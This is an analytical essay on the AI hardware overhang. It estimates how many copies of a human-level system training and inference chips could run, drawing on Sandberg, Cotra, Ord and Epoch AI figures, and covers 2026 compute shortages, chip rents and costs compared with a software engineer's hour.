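Much of the talk was about whether better hardware had produced better AI. Shulman and Sandberg found a link in chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, but in many fields it was weak, and better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that AI depended on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Ten thousand researchers working for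 one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

If hardware is the obstacle, somebody builds the first human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. Running it uses that computer's full capacity, which leaves little for more copies, and an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as computing power grows. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving for years after it passes the human level. Once someone finds the missing idea, the same budget buys far more computing power than one copy needs, and the developer can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would be gradual and a late one abrupt, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and gradual.

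The historical evidence looks weaker now than it did in 2010. By Moravec's account, a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990, so for half of the period AI researchers hardly used the extra hardware. They did use the next billionfold increase, in training compute from AlexNet to Grok 4. Algorithms also improved in those years, but this time AI improved radically as compute grew, going from sorting photographs to writing software and answering questions on almost any subject.

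### The chips that trained the system

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software for them appears. In the alternative case, the software comes before cheap hardware, and the first systems are expensive and rare. Neither definition mentions training, nor does Sandberg's summary. If a program only has to be written, a project can finish it on a computer just big enough to run it. A neural network also has to be trained, so its developer needs the hardware for training before there is a finished system to run.

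Suppose training takes C FLOP and lasts T seconds, and one copy of the finished system needs F FLOP/s. The training chips have been delivering C ÷ T FLOP/s, so afterwards they can run

copies = C ÷ (T × F)

The table applies this to several of Cotra's anchors, for a 100-day training run (8.64 million seconds). It uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy for the lifetime anchors and Cotra's 10¹⁶ for the others.

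| Training requirement | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies the same chips can run |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 120 |
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 1.2 million |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 120 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 350 billion |

Even a network that learned as efficiently as a person would start with about 120 copies, because no developer would want to spend 32 years training it. Fitting 32 years of computation into 100 days takes hardware about 120 times as fast as one copy needs, and the same hardware could then run about 120 copies. The true number could be several times lower, since chips usually run further below their peak speed when serving users than when training. Better algorithms would also reduce the training compute, and the number of copies with it, unless they reduced the compute needed to run the system by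 as much.

This undermines the prediction that a hardware limit makes early systems rare. If the limit is on training, then training the first human-level system takes about as much computing power as a project can afford, but the project then owns enough chips to run a great many copies. The more training the system needs, the larger this overhang is. By 2026 both of Sandberg's cases applied at once. If Carlsmith's figure for the brain is right, hardware that could run one copy had existed for years without the software, while hardware still limited training.

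Sandberg's claim about growth is still partly right, because after the first large batch of copies, a developer can run more only with more chips or, as in a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms.

### Trading training for thinking time

With reasoning models, the first human-level systems might be rare after all, because a developer can reach a given ability with less training by using more compute to run the model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run millions of copies of it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord pointed out that if each copy uses 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

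Ord gives a rule of thumb that running a system with ten times as much compute can replace about a fivefold increase (0.7 powers of ten) in training compute. With the adjusted lifetime requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP, a developer that lets the system use 100 times as much compute per task needs 25 times less training compute, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the developer reaches that level two years sooner. But it then has 25 times fewer training chips and each copy needs 100 times as much compute, so the chips can run about 460 copies instead of 1.2 million.

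A company racing its competitors has a good reason to make this trade. Its other chips would add to the 460, though perhaps not by a factor of thousands. The rule is also rough, because extra reasoning helps most on problems where somebody can check the answer, and Ord notes that many ways of using it stop helping beyond some point. The first system to match people at mathematics might therefore be slow and expensive to run, while one that matches them at conversation could be cheap from the start.

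Ord thought the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also lists fewer copies and a higher initial cost among the possible effects. Ord saw this as an advantage because safety researchers could study the systems, and political leaders could see them demonstrated, before the systems transformed the economy.

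### How much the chips of 2025 could run

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Blackwell chips could produce. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model that was the most capable downloadable model in May 2026 and about as good as GPT-5.

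A model answers in two stages. It first processes the whole request at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips read all the model's parameters from memory again. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A rack of 72 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds, however many users are waiting for their next token. Each extra user adds about 0.0005 milliseconds, to read the stored data for that user's conversation.

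Each read of the model's parameters serves all of a rack's users, so the rack's total output keeps rising until it has about 870 users, if each request is 8,000 tokens long. After that, the arithmetic units are fully busy and more users only divide the same output. With 25,000-token requests, the limit is about 130 users. So a developer with enough hardware to run one fast copy of such a model can run over a hundred more at little extra cost.

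Epoch compared this simple model with 111 measured runs and reduced its estimate to 400,000 output tokens a second for the older type of Blackwell rack. It assumed that a user wants at least 35 tokens a second, which allows

400,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 11,400 simultaneous streams

per rack. The rack's peak speed is 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, so each stream takes up

7.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 11,400 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

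or about a sixteenth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for a brain. The model itself needs much less. It uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which at 2 FLOP each and 35 tokens a second comes to 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. But it also reads eight tokens for every one it writes, and no rack works at its peak speed all the time.

The advantage over the brain disappears when requests are long. The token totals in the table are Epoch's estimates for all the Blackwell chips. Epoch did not make the rough calculations in the last two columns, which are based on those totals.

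| Length of request | Output tokens per second | Streams at 35 tokens a second | Peak FLOP/s per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (ordinary questions) | 20 billion | 570 million | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 25,000 tokens (typical programming agent) | 6 billion | 170 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million | 14 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

A stream with a long request needs three times the computing power Carlsmith estimates for a brain. This is probably too high for real agents, because Epoch treats every request as new, while an agent working through many steps can keep most of the earlier text in memory. Still, a human-level worker would need to remember at least what it did that morning, so the bottom row may be a better guide to the first human-level systems than the top row.

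### Why a stream is not a worker

Fourteen million streams could do the work of fewer or more than fourteen million people. A stream running around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. By Epoch's earlier estimate, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for eight hours of such work. If Kimi K2.6 needs about as many, one stream does as much in a day as a person does in 0.4 to 4 workdays. The streams in the last two rows of the table would then do the work of 5 million to 650 million people on tasks the model can complete.

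Other assumptions give quite different totals. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026, assuming each produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second. Epoch estimated 7 million for OpenAI alone. The two estimates count different chips by different methods, so their similarity doesn't support either one.

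None of these calculations includes the work that models fail at. In Epoch's November test, described earlier, six leading models fell short of its standard for employees on every task. People have to find the mistakes, so a company using such models can run out of people before it runs out of chips. If checking an hour of AI work takes ten minutes, one person can supervise six AI workers, and 14 million AI workers would need over 2 million supervisors.

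Research on AI itself may be different, because it employs so few people. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading laboratories at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5, 400,000 digital workers, is 40 times that number. A laboratory with a system that could do the whole job would not need a large overhang to run more copies of it than the laboratory has staff.

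### Signs of shortage in 2026

Capacity for running a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Demand appears to grow much faster. Both Google's token count and an estimate for all providers rose about tenfold in a year. Epoch used the heaviest users to estimate potential demand for a large model. Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers use several times that. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at similar rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

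With 25,000-token requests, the Blackwell chips could supply 6 billion. That is 1.5 to 30 times the demand, but if demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the margin shrinks by a factor of 2.9 each year. By the formula used throughout, it would last

ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.9) ≈ 0.4 years to ln(30) ÷ ln(2.9) ≈ 3.2 years

from the end of 2025. With the longest requests, the chips could supply 500 million tokens a second, so by the higher estimate demand had already outgrown them. Epoch stresses that these figures are uncertain. Many of the tokens in the growth figures came from small models, and a total that includes every answer in Google's search results says little about the demand for a trillion-parameter one.

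Users noticed a shortage of computing power in the spring. In late March, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, Scientific American reports. Anthropic counted peak-hour sessions more heavily toward those limits and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its programming assistant each week rose to 4 million. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip rents early that year, because both were buying and renting as much computing power as they could.

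These limits show that companies could not serve everybody at the prices they charged, but not that every chip was busy serving users. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that, according to recent reports, about 60% of AI companies' compute went to research and development. A company that stopped this work could therefore serve about 2.5 times as many tokens. This research compute was the closest thing the industry had to a hardware overhang, and a laboratory with a human-level system could use it immediately.

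In November, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by The Information. It attributes the fall to new US export controls, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the American market, and to expensive loans and slow data-centre construction, which reduced demand. SpaceX cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) adds that Anthropic reportedly would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. Some start-ups also had more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

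The change does not affect all compute equally. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the cut but said that rents for large clusters, which companies use to train models, were still rising. A model like Kimi K2.6 fits in one rack, so a small cluster can run it. If the trend lasts, compute for running models will become easier to get while compute for training them stays scarce. A few weeks of prices aren't enough to establish that, and as late as 18 November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

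### The price of an hour's work

At $12 per chip-hour, renting all 3.4 million Blackwell chips would cost about $41 million an hour. Divided among the streams in the table, that comes to 7 cents an hour for each stream with short requests, 24 cents with medium ones and $2.90 with long ones. Epoch puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. So even at tight-market rents, the hardware for a GPT-5-level stream costs far less than a software engineer.

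Customers pay more than the rent, especially for the best models. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for a task that takes an engineer an hour. That sum covered only the tokens the model wrote, and an agent reads far more than it writes. The reports about Apple allow a fuller comparison for 2026. Its limit of $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, together with the reading that goes with them, or about 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If an hour's task still takes 100,000 to 1 million output tokens, the cost is:

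| Worker | Cost of a task that takes a person an hour |
|---|---|
| Software engineer | $50–100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $6–60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1.20–12 |

The leading model was usually cheaper than the engineer, but could cost as much on tasks that took many tokens. Including failed attempts and the time people spend checking would raise both AI figures. Apple's reported limit of $300 a day is between 38% and 75% of an engineer's pay, which also suggests that the costs had become close.

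The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five tests of mathematics, science and games, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that quickly.

This is compatible with a shortage because the two facts concern different models. Better chips account for about 1.49-fold of the 13-fold fall. If most of the remaining factor of nine comes from more efficient models, and capacity in chips grows 3.4-fold, the world's capacity to run models at last year's level of performance grows about 30-fold a year, more than enough to meet a tenfold rise in demand. But when a model becomes good enough to work on a program for hours, users give it jobs that take a thousand times as many tokens as a question did, and they want the newest model for those jobs. Epoch expects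 everyday uses to move to smaller, cheaper models, while the largest ones are used for work such as programming, where customers will pay for them.

Prices also understate the shortage. Heim observed that AI companies preferred usage limits to higher prices, so that everybody could at least try the product. A subscriber who reaches a limit after 20 minutes faces a shortage, even though the subscription price hasn't changed. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use of large models rose 79% that month, while the average price fell 39% and total spending rose only 8%. One month of data from a minor news site is weak evidence, but it is consistent with customers quickly finding new uses for tokens as they get cheaper.

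The same figures suggest how long the first human-level systems could stay rare. Suppose the first one needs 100 times as much compute as a long-request stream in the table. The Blackwell chips of 2025 could run about 140,000 copies, at a hardware cost of $290 an hour each. That is more than most people earn, as Ord expected. But some lawyers charge more, so there would be customers long before the price of the hardware fell to Moravec's $1,000. If the hourly price then fell 13-fold a year, it would drop below $50 in about eight months. It might fall more slowly for the hardest work, since the tests behind the 13-fold figure have clear answers and developers have had years to optimise for them.

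### Chips that already have work

In Sandberg's software-limited case, the sudden change comes from switching hardware to AI from other uses. The chips of 2026, by contrast, exist because AI was already useful, and they were already running models almost as good as the next ones. When a company finishes a better model, it loads it onto the same chips. Many copies of the new model can run on the first day, but they replace many copies of the old one, so the amount of work done need not jump.

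The amount of useful AI work could still jump if the new model no longer needs supervision, even if ability improves gradually and no chips are idle. As long as people have to check the results, they limit how much AI work a company can use, and much of the running capacity is worth little. A system reliable enough to work alone would remove that limit for every copy at once.

Delays in training also increase the number of copies. In 2010 Sandberg considered slowing Moore's law to avoid a large overhang, but doubted that anybody would want to. Companies are now more likely to delay training while chip production continues, which enlarges the overhang. If running capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, it increases by about 15% in the six weeks of Anthropic's delay. If every developer waited a year, the first human-level system would start with 3.4 times as many copies.
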